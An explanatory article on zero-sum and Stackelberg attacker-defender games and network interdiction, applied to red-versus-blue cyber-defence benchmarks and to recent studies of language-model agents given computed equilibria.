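# Zero-sum attacker-defender games on networks as a model for red-versus-blue tests of AI agents

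## The attacker-defender game and the minimax theorem

A red-versus-blue test puts two agents on one computer network, usually a simulated one. The red agent tries to compromise the network and the blue agent tries to protect it. Researchers use these tests to train and compare automated defenders, because nobody can let an agent learn by trial and error against live intrusions on a working network. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. The evidence for learned defence therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds. Language models now play both roles too. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), language-model attackers had success rates of 41 to 100 per cent on undefended practice networks, and of 0 to 55 per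 cent when a defending agent was added.

The oldest formal model of the contest is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about these games, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Unlike a list of test scores, the theorem gives a defender a limit on average losses that holds against every attacker in the model, including attackers nobody has built yet.

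### A test on a factory network

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition to build a blue agent for a small factory network. The first of the network's three subnets holds user machines, the next holds the servers that support them, and the last holds the operational server, which the factory needs to run. Red starts every episode with root access (full control) on one user machine. To do serious harm, it has to find other machines, identify the services they run, exploit one of those services, raise its privileges to root, and repeat these steps until it reaches the operational server, where it can carry out an action named Impact.

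Blue takes one action per step. It can look around (Monitor, Analyse), set up decoy services that slow red down, or clean up with Remove or Restore. Remove fails if red already has root, while Restore always works but carries a penalty. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, count 13 hosts and 145 possible blue actions, and blue sees the network only through 52 bits, four for each host. A perfect score is zero, and at every step blue loses 0.1 points for each user machine beyond the first on which red has root, 1 point for each server on which red has root, 1 point for a Restore, and 10 points if red completes an Impact on the operational server.

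The competition had nearly all the parts of a game: two players, a set of actions for each, a rule for what each observes, and a payoff. But the red agent followed one of three scripts instead of choosing its own actions. B-line started with knowledge of the network and took the shortest route to the operational server. Meander worked through the subnets one by one, and the third script did nothing. The organisers ran every blue agent against every script for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths.

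In these results, the better defender depends on the attacker, so testing against one fixed opponent is not enough. Over 100 steps, the first entry in the published table, a hierarchical agent that switches between specialist policies, lost about 13.8 points to B-line and 16.6 to Meander. The second, an ensemble of trained networks, lost about 11.4 and 19.4. If red can choose its script and blue its agent, red does better with Meander against either agent, and blue does better against Meander with the hierarchical agent. Play therefore settles on Meander against the hierarchical agent, with a loss of about 16.6 for blue. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

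Modelling this as a zero-sum game means choosing to give red the exact negative of blue's score. Blue loses a point for each Restore, so red would gain a point whenever blue restored a machine, even a healthy one. A red agent trained on that score would have a reason to cause false alarms.

### Two hosts, one defender

Often play does not settle on a single pair of plans, and two hosts are enough to show it. Host A is worth 3 and host B is worth 1. Red can attack one of them and blue can cover one, neither sees the other's choice, and an attack on a covered host fails. The game appears with two military installations in place of the hosts in RAND's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer that brought game theory to a general readership, and the players there already have the names Red and Blue. Blue's losses are:

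| | Blue covers A | Blue covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks A | 0 | 3 |
| Red attacks B | 1 | 0 |

If blue always covers A, the valuable host, red attacks B every time and blue loses 1. If blue always covers B, red attacks A and blue loses 3. Red's reply in each case is a best response, the strategy that earns its player the most against a given opponent strategy. Always covering the same host is a pure strategy, meaning a single complete plan. No pair of pure strategies in this table is stable, because in every pair, one side would do better by switching. According to *The Compleat Strategyst*, a random two-by-two table has a stable pair two times in three, but a random nine-by-nine table has one less than once in a thousand.

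Blue does better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over complete plans. Blue draws one plan from it for each play. Let *p* be the probability that blue covers A. Blue then loses 3(1 − *p*) on average if red attacks A, and *p* if red attacks B. Raising *p* lowers the first loss and raises the second, so blue's worst-case average loss is smallest when the two are equal, at *p* = 3/4. Blue then loses 3/4 on average whichever host red attacks.

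Red can calculate its own best mix in the same way. If it attacks A with probability *q*, blue loses 1 − *q* by covering A and 3*q* by covering B. These are equal at *q* = 1/4, where blue again loses 3/4. Red therefore aims three attacks in four at B, the less valuable host, which makes sense given that blue guards A, the more valuable one, three times in four.

The value of the game, the average loss at equilibrium, is 3/4. Blue's mixture is its minimax strategy, which makes its worst-case average loss as small as possible. Any other mixture leaves blue open to a larger loss, and exploitability measures how much larger. In general, exploitability is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response. For a fixed defender, *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) defines it in a form that reduces to worst-case loss minus the game's value.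 Always covering A has an exploitability of 1/4, tossing a fair coin 3/4, and always covering B 9/4. Exploitability matters most for a frozen defender, a trained blue agent whose policy stays fixed during testing, because it cannot correct a weakness once red has found it.

In the RAND version the value is 3¼, because the payoffs are what blue keeps out of a total of 4, but the mixtures are the same. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes the value but not how either side should play, so a game whose payoffs always sum to a fixed total can be treated as a zero-sum game.

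Minimax play can also lose more than necessary against an opponent who plays badly. If red attacks A every time, blue's mixture still loses 3/4 on average, though always covering A would lose nothing. In a two-by-two game where optimal play requires mixing, blue's minimax strategy gets no benefit from red's mistakes. In larger games it can get some, since red may pick a plan that does worse than the game's value against blue's mixture.

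Real hosts also sit on a network that red has to cross. Blue's problem of choosing which links or nodes to block or inspect is called network interdiction.

### The theorem and the linear program

Write *L* for the table of losses, with a row for each of red's pure strategies and a column for each of blue's. Let *x* be blue's mixture and *y* red's. Blue's average loss is *y*ᵀ*Lx*, the sum of all the entries in the table, each weighted by the probability that play lands on it. In the notation of von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, lightly adapted, the minimax theorem is:

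min over *x* of (max over *y* of *y*ᵀ*Lx*) = *v* = max over *y* of (min over *x* of *y*ᵀ*Lx*)

On the left side, blue fixes its mixture and red replies, while on the right side the roles are reversed. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the left side is at least as large as the right in any game. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal, and *v* is their common value.

The theorem requires two players, opposed payoffs, finitely many pure strategies on each side, and freedom to randomise. Without randomising, the two-host game has no single value, because blue loses 1 if it has to show its plan first and 0 if red does. With infinitely many pure strategies the equality can fail, though it still holds under extra conditions on the shape of the strategy sets and payoffs, which *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and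 Roijers, 2016) sets out. With three players, or with payoffs that are not opposed, a finite game still has a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff if the others deviate. Li and colleagues report that even approximating an equilibrium in such games is computationally hard in general, while two-player zero-sum games have efficient methods.

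The standard method is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Red's average payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of its payoffs from pure strategies, so it can never exceed the best of them. Blue therefore only has to guard against red's pure strategies, one constraint for each:

minimise *v* subject to Σⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *v* for every red strategy *i*, with Σⱼ *x*ⱼ = 1 and every *x*ⱼ ≥ 0

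For the two hosts, the constraints are 3(1 − *p*) ≤ *v* and *p* ≤ *v*. Dividing the first by 3 and adding the second gives 1 ≤ 4*v*/3, so *v* is at least 3/4, and *p* = 3/4 achieves this minimum. Red maximises *u* subject to 3*q* ≥ *u* and 1 − *q* ≥ *u*, and the same steps show that *u* is at most 3/4.

The two answers are equal because red's program is the dual of blue's. By the duality theorem of linear programming, if two dual programs both have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. This is the usual proof of the minimax theorem today. Linear programming and game theory have been closely connected from the start. When George Dantzig explained his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality that von Stengel, following Dantzig, calls "eye-popping".

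### Many steps and hidden information

A partially observable stochastic game can model a contest of a hundred steps on 13 machines, as well as one choice between two hosts. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) models the attack and defence of an enterprise network this way. The network's true state includes which machines red controls, which vulnerabilities remain and what defences are in place. At each step both sides act, red receives a reward and blue receives its negative, and the state changes at random in a way that depends on both actions. Neither side necessarily sees the state. Each gets its own partial observations and can base its actions only on its history, the record of what it has done and seen. A strategy is a policy, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history.

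*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) explains that the minimax theorem still applies if the game has a fixed number of steps, finite sets of states, actions and observations, and players who remember their full histories. Each side then has a finite number of pure policies, so one could in principle list one side's policies as the rows and the other's as the columns of one very large table. Because the players have perfect memory, an agent can get the same result by drawing a complete policy at the start or by randomising at each step with suitable probabilities. An agent that reads only its latest observation chooses from a smaller set of policies, and the best of those may have a worse guarantee.

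The table is too large to write out. If blue has 145 actions and sees one of two signals after each step, a pure policy for a three-step game must name an action in seven situations (one at the start, two after the first signal, four after the second). That makes 145⁷ policies, more than a thousand trillion. Wiggers and colleagues say that converting the game to a table is possible in theory but infeasible in practice, and they judge the more compact form, a tree of all possible histories, intractable as well. Researchers who have only a simulator build up a small part of the table instead. For example, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) grows each side's pool of learned policies by repeatedly training best responses to the other side's current mixture.

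### What the defender can count on

If blue plays a minimax strategy, its average loss is at most *v* against every red strategy in the game, and no other blue strategy can guarantee a lower limit. This holds even if blue cannot predict what red will do and red is not rational. A trained policy is rarely exactly minimax, but its average loss is at most *v* plus the policy's exploitability.

Blue's guarantee holds even if red knows blue's probabilities, as long as red does not see the draw. In the two-host game, a red agent that saw the draw would always attack the uncovered host and gain 1.5 on average, twice the value of the game. Games in which blue openly commits first have a separate solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which red observes blue's strategy, best-responds, and breaks ties in blue's favor.

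The limit applies only to the average loss, so blue can lose more in a single play. At the two-host equilibrium, blue loses the full 3 points one time in sixteen. If red always attacks A, blue loses them one time in four. An owner who could not survive that loss even once would need a different payoff or a different measure of risk.

The theorem's guarantee also applies only to the actions in the table, and one missing row can change both the value of the game and the best strategy. Suppose red can attack both hosts at once. Blue's 3-to-1 mixture then loses 1.5 on average, twice the value of the original game. Blue now does best by covering A every time, for a loss of 1, although this is a pure strategy that red could exploit in the original game.

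Somebody also has to write down the payoffs. The written objective is the reward on which a defender trains, and it states only part of the intended objective, which is what the defender's owners want. In Yawning Titan, another widely used simulator, blue loses 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, and gains half a point for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues call these values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. In CAGE Challenge 4, the benchmark on which researchers now compare teams of learned defenders, the reward includes a one-point penalty for Restore that the reward tables in the documentation do not list. Rice and colleagues traced 41.4 per cent of the losses of one leading defender, KEEP, to this penalty. A minimax strategy for that game would limit the total loss with the penalty included, so it might allow more damage to the network in order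 to restore fewer machines.

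## Network interdiction: how the graph shapes the best attack and defence

In the two-host game, red could attack either host directly. When red has to cross a network first, a graph can represent the game, with machines as nodes and connections as links. Red's pure strategies are then paths from an entry point to a target, and blue's are sets of links or nodes to inspect or block. Both players can have too many strategies to list, but the shape of the graph is enough to solve some of these games without writing out the payoff table.

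### One inspector and one intruder

Washburn and Wood (1995) solved the basic case in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*. They had in mind US and allied forces watching for drug smugglers on river, road and air routes in Latin America and the Caribbean, but the same game fits an intruder on a computer network. Red picks a path and blue picks one link to inspect, neither seeing the other's choice. Blue detects red with a known probability *p*ₖ if red's path includes the inspected link *k*, and with probability zero if it doesn't. Blue's loss is the probability that red gets through, so blue tries to maximise the probability of detection and red tries to minimise it.

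The solution depends on cuts. A cut is a set of links that contains at least one link from every path between the entry point and the target. Suppose blue inspects only the links of one cut, with probabilities proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. Write *S* for the sum of 1/*p*ₖ over the cut. Blue then inspects link *k* with probability (1/*p*ₖ)/*S*, and detects a red agent crossing it with probability

*p*ₖ × (1/*p*ₖ)/*S* = 1/*S*

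The *p*ₖ cancels, so every link in the cut is equally risky for red. Every path crosses the cut, so blue detects red with probability at least 1/*S* whichever path red takes. Blue should therefore use the cut with the smallest *S*.

Red can limit the detection probability to the same value. Suppose each link *k* has capacity 1/*p*ₖ, and let *F* be the maximum flow from the entry point to the target. That flow divides into paths. If red picks each path with a probability equal to its share of the flow, it uses link *k* with probability at most (1/*p*ₖ)/*F*, so inspecting link *k* detects red with probability at most 1/*F*. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, *F* equals the smallest *S*, so blue can guarantee a detection probability of at least 1/*F*. Since red can keep it from going higher, 1/*F* is the value of the game. Standard flow algorithms find both strategies in polynomial time, even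 when the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network.

If a minimum cut has two links with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their capacities are 2 and 4, so *F* is 6. Blue inspects the first link with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and detects red with probability 1/6 on either link. Blue spends more of its time on the link where its detector is worse. If it split its time evenly, red would always take the second link and be detected with a probability of only 1/8.

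Now suppose those two links lead to a middle machine, from which three more links lead to the target, each with a detection probability of 0.25. These three links form a second cut with a capacity of 12, so blue ignores them. If the owner installs perfect detectors on two of the three, that capacity falls to 6 and the value stays at 1/6. A perfect detector on the third link as well would reduce the capacity to 3, making this the minimum cut and raising the value to 1/3. Protection off the minimum cut therefore raises the value only if there is enough of it to make another cut the smallest. Improving the weaker link on the original cut from 0.25 to 0.5 would, on its own, raise the value from 1/6 to 1/4.

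The theory for links also covers nodes, because a machine's node can be split into two nodes joined by a link that blue can inspect.

### Several inspectors on a city's roads

The game can stay easy to solve with more inspectors, as long as there is only one target. Suppose inspection always detects red and the minimum cut has *c* links. Red then has *c* paths that share no link and can pick one at random, so *m* inspectors catch it with probability at most *m*/*c*. Blue achieves that probability by spreading its inspectors evenly over the cut.

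This solution fails when targets differ in value, as Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) point out in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*. Red may accept a higher risk of capture to reach a more valuable machine, and the best cut for protecting one target may do little to protect another. Blue then has to weigh whole allocations of inspectors against whole paths, and there are too many of both to list. On a fully connected graph of 20 nodes and 190 links, blue can place five inspectors in about 2 billion ways, and red has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths without cycles, counting every pair of endpoints.

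If blue has one inspector, it can decide only how often to cover each link, and add up the coverage along red's path to get red's risk of capture. With two inspectors, this shortcut can overstate the risk, because both may be on red's path and the sum then counts one capture twice. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which three parallel links lead from the entry point to a target worth 1, and a single further link leads on to a target worth *H*. If blue's two inspectors always cover the last link and one of the other three at random, red's expected gain is at most 2/3, however large *H* is. If blue uses the coverage that the shortcut recommends, its expected loss is more than *H*/6. On graphs from Mumbai's road map, the shortcut gave a suboptimal answer in at least 90 per cent of trials, with average errors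 of 215 to 250 points where the average target was worth 500.

Mumbai was the test case because its police had begun to set up road checkpoints after the 2008 attacks. In the game, red travels from the coast to one of several targets and gains the target's value unless there is a checkpoint on its route. Jain and colleagues solved the game exactly with an algorithm that generates strategies only when needed. It solves a small game, adds each side's best response from the full game, and repeats until neither response is an improvement. Finding a best response is NP-hard for both sides, which means no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. Jain and colleagues used integer programming to find both responses.

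Their largest map covered the southern part of the city and had 252 intersections. Red had at least 10¹² possible paths, and blue had about 10¹⁰ ways to place four checkpoints. Solving the game on a desktop computer took 17 seconds with one checkpoint and 34,345 seconds (about nine and a half hours) with four. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe cut the four-checkpoint time to 31 seconds, then solved the game for the whole city, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. This took 130 seconds with ten checkpoints and eight targets but about two hours with five checkpoints, so having fewer checkpoints did not make the problem easier.

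Much of the gain came from replacing most of the exact best responses with quick approximations, and the rest came from using the minimum cut. The algorithm starts with checkpoint plans on the minimum cut for the most valuable target, together with red's best path against each plan. On random graphs of 50 nodes, this start alone reduced the average time from 330 to 77 seconds, while starting from random checkpoints increased it to 435 seconds. The minimum cut is no longer the solution when targets differ in value, but it is still a good starting point. In the 2011 version, starting from cut-based checkpoint plans without red's replies gave no significant gain.

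Each of these solutions still applies only to a particular game. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* reports that such solvers can take days or more when the inputs change, because they do not really overcome the exponential growth in strategies. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) applies the same kind of game beyond roads, to a defender who chooses which packets to inspect. Red sends malicious traffic from several entry points towards computers of differing importance, and blue must keep inspection delays within limits.

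### Blocking links and repairing the damage

Blue can also close links instead of watching them, and the right model then depends on what red wants. If red wants to move as much of something as possible through the network, such as stolen data, blue faces maximum-flow interdiction. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) defines this problem as removing a fixed number of links to make the maximum remaining flow as small as possible. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) instead trades the cost of interdiction against the remaining flow. If red wants to arrive quickly, blue faces shortest-path interdiction and tries to make red's shortest route as long as possible.

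In the standard versions of both problems, red sees the closed links before it moves, so blue commits to a single plan. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general for maximum flow, partly because the effect of closing one link depends on which others are closed. Closing one of two equally short routes doesn't delay red unless blue also closes the other, so blue can't choose links by ranking the effect of closing each one alone.

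Detection fits the shortest-path model too. Suppose blue has fixed detectors on many links and they work independently. Red's chance of evading every detector on a path is the product of its chances on each link. Taking minus the logarithm of each chance turns the product into a sum, so if these values are used as link lengths, red's safest path is the shortest one.

None of these models lets blue respond after the attack. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a defender-attacker-defender model with three stages. The defender first hardens some parts of a system, the attacker then destroys some of what remains vulnerable, and the defender finally operates the damaged system as well as it can. In symbols, the problem is

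min over *w* (max over *x* (min over *y* of the operating cost))

where *w* is the hardening, *x* is an attack that the hardening allows, and *y* is a way to run what is left. If the last stage is a linear program, its dual is a maximisation that can be merged with the attacker's.

Blue's ability to reroute traffic in the last stage can change which links it should harden. Suppose blue can harden one of two links, and red can then destroy one. Link A carries 10 units of traffic and has a spare that can carry all of it, while link B carries 6 units and has no spare. If blue ignores the spare, it hardens A, and red destroys B for a loss of 6. If blue accounts for rerouting, it hardens B and loses nothing. In a red-versus-blue test, the designers have usually made the hardening decisions before the episode starts, so a blue agent's score is weak evidence of whether those decisions were good.

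### From roads to attack graphs

Applying any of this to an intruder requires an attack graph. Its nodes are hosts, or levels of access to a host, and its links are steps red can take from one to another. The same machine can therefore appear twice, once for ordinary access and once for root. A path is a complete intrusion, and a cut is a set of steps that contains at least one step from every intrusion. On the factory network in CAGE Challenge 2, for example, the steps that take red from the user machines to the servers form a cut if red has no other way to reach them.

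The theory makes some testable predictions about trained agents. Blue's inspections should concentrate on the links of a minimum cut or, if targets differ in value, on a small set of links that together guard the valuable targets. Blue should randomise among those links and inspect those with poor detection more often. It should inspect the same link every time only if all paths pass through it. Better detection on other links should leave blue's worst-case score unchanged. To check this, a tester could improve a detector outside the cut and retrain both agents. If the score changes, either training has not reached equilibrium or the graph is missing some of red's paths.

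All of this assumes that blue inspects a link for the whole time red might cross it. If red can cross while blue is inspecting another link, timing also matters, and even a bottleneck may not be the best place to inspect.

### Agents with an equilibrium in their instructions

Two studies from 2026 gave language models equilibria computed on attack graphs. Neither varied the protection outside the cut, but both are relevant to concentration and randomising.

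Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put the equilibrium into the instructions of a working agent. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, the company that makes the agent and the language model it uses. In their system, a language model reads the agent's log and extracts an attack graph of 4 to 25 nodes. A solver then computes an equilibrium in less than 5 milliseconds. The system adds a short summary of the result to the agent's instructions and repeats the process about every 80 tool calls.

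The underlying game is zero-sum, but its timing differs from Washburn and Wood's. Red is already somewhere on the graph and advances at random, by two links on average between inspections. Blue inspects one node and catches red only if red is there then. In the paper's worked example, all of red's listed paths go through the same early node, but in equilibrium blue never inspects it. Blue still randomises over a cut, but a later one, made up of two nodes that together cover every listed path. It inspects one of them 67 per cent of the time and the other 33 per cent. Red takes the path through the less-watched node 67 per cent of the time.

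The numbers on the graph are a weaker point. In the original version of this game, experts estimated the probability that each attack step would succeed. The new system scores each step by the number of messages, amount of text and money the agent used to reach the next vulnerability. The resulting strategy is optimal for those scores but may not be optimal for the actual probabilities of success, because a step that took a long conversation isn't necessarily likely to fail.

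The first experiment tested an attacker alone, in 44 runs at a single practice exercise with a limit of 40 minutes. The agent succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without guidance, 3 of 15 with a digest that fixed rules had assembled from the equilibrium, and 6 of 14 with a digest that a language model had written. The abstract highlights a rise from 20.0 to 42.9 per cent, but this compares the two kinds of digest and does not measure the effect of adding guidance. The comparison with no guidance shows a larger rise, from 13.3 to 42.9 per cent, but the samples are very small. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine if the digest had no effect.

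It's also unclear how much the equilibrium contributed. Both digests drew on the same kind of equilibrium, and the rule-based one produced one more success than no guidance. The language model may have written better advice about the graph. The study did not include a digest from the same model with the graph but without the equilibrium, which would have separated the two explanations.

The second experiment is closer to a red-versus-blue test. Teams made up of an attacking and a defending agent played each other in two exercises that the study rates "very easy". The percentages suggest about 20 matches per pairing, although a caption gives 25. These are the results against a team with no guidance, with ties making up the rest:

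| Who received guidance | First exercise: won / lost | Second exercise: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, with one shared graph | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

In both exercises, guiding only the defender helped and guiding only the attacker hurt. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suspect that guided attackers fixated on paths that had stopped working. That would fit the theory, because red's equilibrium strategy is mixed, and an agent that always follows its most likely path is playing a pure strategy that a defender can anticipate. But the differences are small. In the second exercise, guiding the defender seems to have produced five wins and three losses. The study's claim that a shared graph wins "roughly 2:1" is based only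 on the second exercise, and the margin in the first was about eight wins to seven. The matches also don't measure worst-case performance, because the opponent in each pairing was fixed and had not been trained to beat the guided team.

*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) did measure the worst case. Blue defends a mobile network, such as a military one in the field, where machines keep leaving and each departure can change the best defence. Blue has one honeypot, a monitored decoy with no legitimate use, and chooses which link to put it on. Red chooses a path to one of the targets. An exact solver computed the equilibrium after each departure on random graphs of 8 to 25 nodes. The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight language models on 1,047 of these solutions, then tested whether the models could produce the right probabilities in 1,524 further cases,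 scoring each answer by its exploitability.

| Defender | Average exploitability |
|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 |
| Best fine-tuned model (Mistral-7B) | 217 |
| Equal probability on every placement | 480 |
| Best model without fine-tuning (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 511 |
| Rule that favours central links | 636 |

For scale, blue's average payoff at equilibrium was about −364. The result for central links supports the prediction about randomising, because a defender that always favours those links is predictable and red's best response is to go around them. Spreading the honeypot evenly over every placement did better, even though it used no information about the graph. The equilibrium did much better than either strategy and typically used only three to five placements. None of the ten models without fine-tuning, including four commercial ones, beat the even spread.

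The fine-tuned models' results are less impressive than they look in the table. In 964 of the test cases, the departing machine was not on any attack path, so red's options stayed the same. In these cases, the best model's exploitability was 91, against 497 for the even spread. In the other 560 cases, the departure changed red's options, and the best model scored 433, against 451 for the even spread. The other five fine-tuned models did worse than the even spread in those cases. Sayed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models which departures matter, but a simpler explanation is that the models remembered solutions from training. The data were divided by departure and not by graph, so the same graph can appear in both training and testing. If two machines leave the same graph and neither was on an attack path, the two games have nearly the same solution.

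The game also has an odd rule that lets red keep collecting points after it touches the honeypot. In the paper's small example, blue catches red at the first step, but red still reaches the target and blue finishes with −293. This scoring favours placing decoys next to the targets over detecting red early, which most owners would not want if detecting red lets them stop it.

Fine-tuning did not make the models reliable or fast either. The best one gave a valid probability distribution in only 72 per cent of cases. The models took between 1.3 and 20.5 seconds per answer, while the solver took 0.1 seconds. Sayed and colleagues argue that the models would outperform the solver on larger networks with more honeypots, where listing every strategy becomes impossible, but they tested only one honeypot and at most 25 nodes. On larger networks the models would also have to outperform solvers that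 do not list every strategy, like those that computed checkpoint placements across Mumbai.

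## Moving first: what changes when the attacker can study the defender

In the checkpoint games, neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. Those games leave out the advantage of an intruder who watches a network for weeks, or of a red agent that plays thousands of practice episodes against a frozen defender. A Stackelberg game includes this advantage by having one player, the leader, commit to a strategy that the other, the follower, observes and best-responds to. In security models, blue leads and red follows. Leading can benefit blue when the payoffs are not exactly opposed, even though red observes its strategy.

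### How commitment can pay

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the advantage of moving first with a two-by-two game. Each cell gives blue's payoff and then red's, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Red plays c | Red plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Blue plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Blue plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, blue plays a, because it earns 1 more than b whatever red does. Red can work this out, so it plays c, and both get 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If blue can commit to b and prove it to red, red plays d and blue gets 2. Blue can do better still by committing to a mixture of a and b. Red prefers d as long as blue plays b more than half the time, so blue can play b with probability 0.51 and earn 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. If blue plays b exactly half the time, red is indifferent between c and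 d, and blue gets 2.5 if red chooses d.

The commitment has to be binding because, once red has settled on d, blue would rather play a every time and get 3. A red player who suspected this would go back to c. Red also has to see the mixture but not the action drawn from it, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. If blue tossed a coin and showed red the result, red would answer a with c and b with d, and blue would average only 1.5.

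If red breaks ties in blue's favour, blue does at least as well by committing to its best mixed strategy as it would in any Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a more general version that compares the full range of payoffs a leader can get. In a zero-sum game, blue also gains nothing by committing, because its best commitment is its minimax strategy, which it would already play in equilibrium.

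Commitment also makes the computation easier. For each of red's pure strategies, a linear program finds blue's mixed strategy with the highest expected payoff among those that keep red's strategy a best response. Blue then picks the best of these mixed strategies. This takes polynomial time, while no polynomial-time method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

### Four payoffs for each target

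In a security game, red attacks one target from a list. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if blue covers it and one for each side if blue doesn't. The only restriction is that covering the attacked target helps blue and hurts red. The game need not be zero-sum, or even belong to the wider class of strategically zero-sum games, which keeps most of the useful properties of zero-sum games.

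Blue has a limited number of resources, such as patrols, and assigns each one to a schedule, which is a set of targets that the resource covers together. A mixture over these assignments gives every target *t* a coverage probability *c*ₜ. If red attacks *t*, blue's expected payoff is

*c*ₜ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*ₜ) × (payoff if uncovered)

and red's has the same form. Write *U*(*x*, *t*) for blue's expected payoff when it plays mixture *x* and red attacks *t*, and *BR*(*x*) for the set of red's best responses to *x*. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, blue chooses the *x* that achieves

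max over *x* of (max over *t* in *BR*(*x*) of *U*(*x*, *t*))

and red attacks the target that achieves the inner maximum. That inner maximum is the tie-breaking rule, since it means that if several targets are equally good for red, red attacks the one that blue likes best.

Blue has to know red's payoffs to find this equilibrium, but red only has to observe blue's mixture. In a Nash equilibrium, red has to predict blue's mixture, which requires knowing blue's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues think that assumption is harder to justify in practice and suggest this may be why deployed systems use the Stackelberg model. According to An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one such system, ARMOR, in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted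 another, IRIS, in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights.

### Why the order often makes no difference

These systems assume that red watches blue before it attacks. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, in a large class of security games, the strategy blue chooses under this assumption is still a correct choice if red attacks without watching first.

In the two-host game, red still gains 3 from host A or 1 from host B if the host is uncovered, and blue can cover one of them. Suppose that blue now loses 3 if red takes A and 6 if red takes B, perhaps because B holds customer records that red cannot sell. In the Nash equilibrium, blue still covers A three times in four, even though losing B is now twice as bad for blue as losing A. Only red's strategy changes, from attacking A one time in four to two times in three.

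Red's probabilities have to change because they determine whether blue is willing to mix. Blue's benefit from covering a host is the probability that red attacks it times the loss that coverage prevents. This is 2/3 × 3 = 2 for A and 1/3 × 6 = 2 for B, so blue is indifferent between covering A and covering B.

The general proof converts any security game into a zero-sum one by replacing blue's payoffs with the negative of red's. A side's stake in a target is the difference that covering the target makes to that side's payoff. The proof multiplies red's probability of attacking each target by the ratio of blue's stake to red's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this turns 2/3 and 1/3 back into 1/4 and 3/4. After the conversion, blue ranks its own strategies as it did before and red's payoffs haven't changed, so a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the original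 game if and only if the converted pair is an equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

Blue's Nash strategies are therefore exactly its minimax strategies in the zero-sum version, the ones that keep red's best payoff as low as possible. For the same reason, the equilibria are interchangeable, as in any zero-sum game. If there are several, blue can take its strategy from one and red from another, and the result is still an equilibrium. Red's payoff is the same in all of them, though blue's can vary.

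The strategy that minimizes red's payoff can differ from the one that minimizes blue's worst-case loss. In another of the paper's examples, red earns at least 2 from attacking the first target and at most 1 from attacking the second, so it always attacks the first. Blue's equilibrium strategy is to cover the first target, and it then loses nothing. Judged only by blue's own payoffs, the safest strategy is to cover the second target, where blue would lose 2 from an attack if the target is covered and 3 if it isn't. But since red still attacks the first target, blue loses 1 by playing the safe strategy.

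The result about commitment also requires that any subset of a schedule be a schedule, so a patrol that can cover three targets can also cover only two of them. Under this condition, every strong Stackelberg strategy for blue is also a Nash strategy. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose blue's best commitment left red with a higher payoff than a minimax strategy would. Because blue can drop single targets from a patrol, it could start from the minimax strategy and reduce coverage of the targets red favoured under the original commitment, just until red slightly preferred them to all others. Red would still attack one of those targets, but each would have more coverage than under the original commitment. Blue would therefore be better off, so the original commitment couldn't have been the best.

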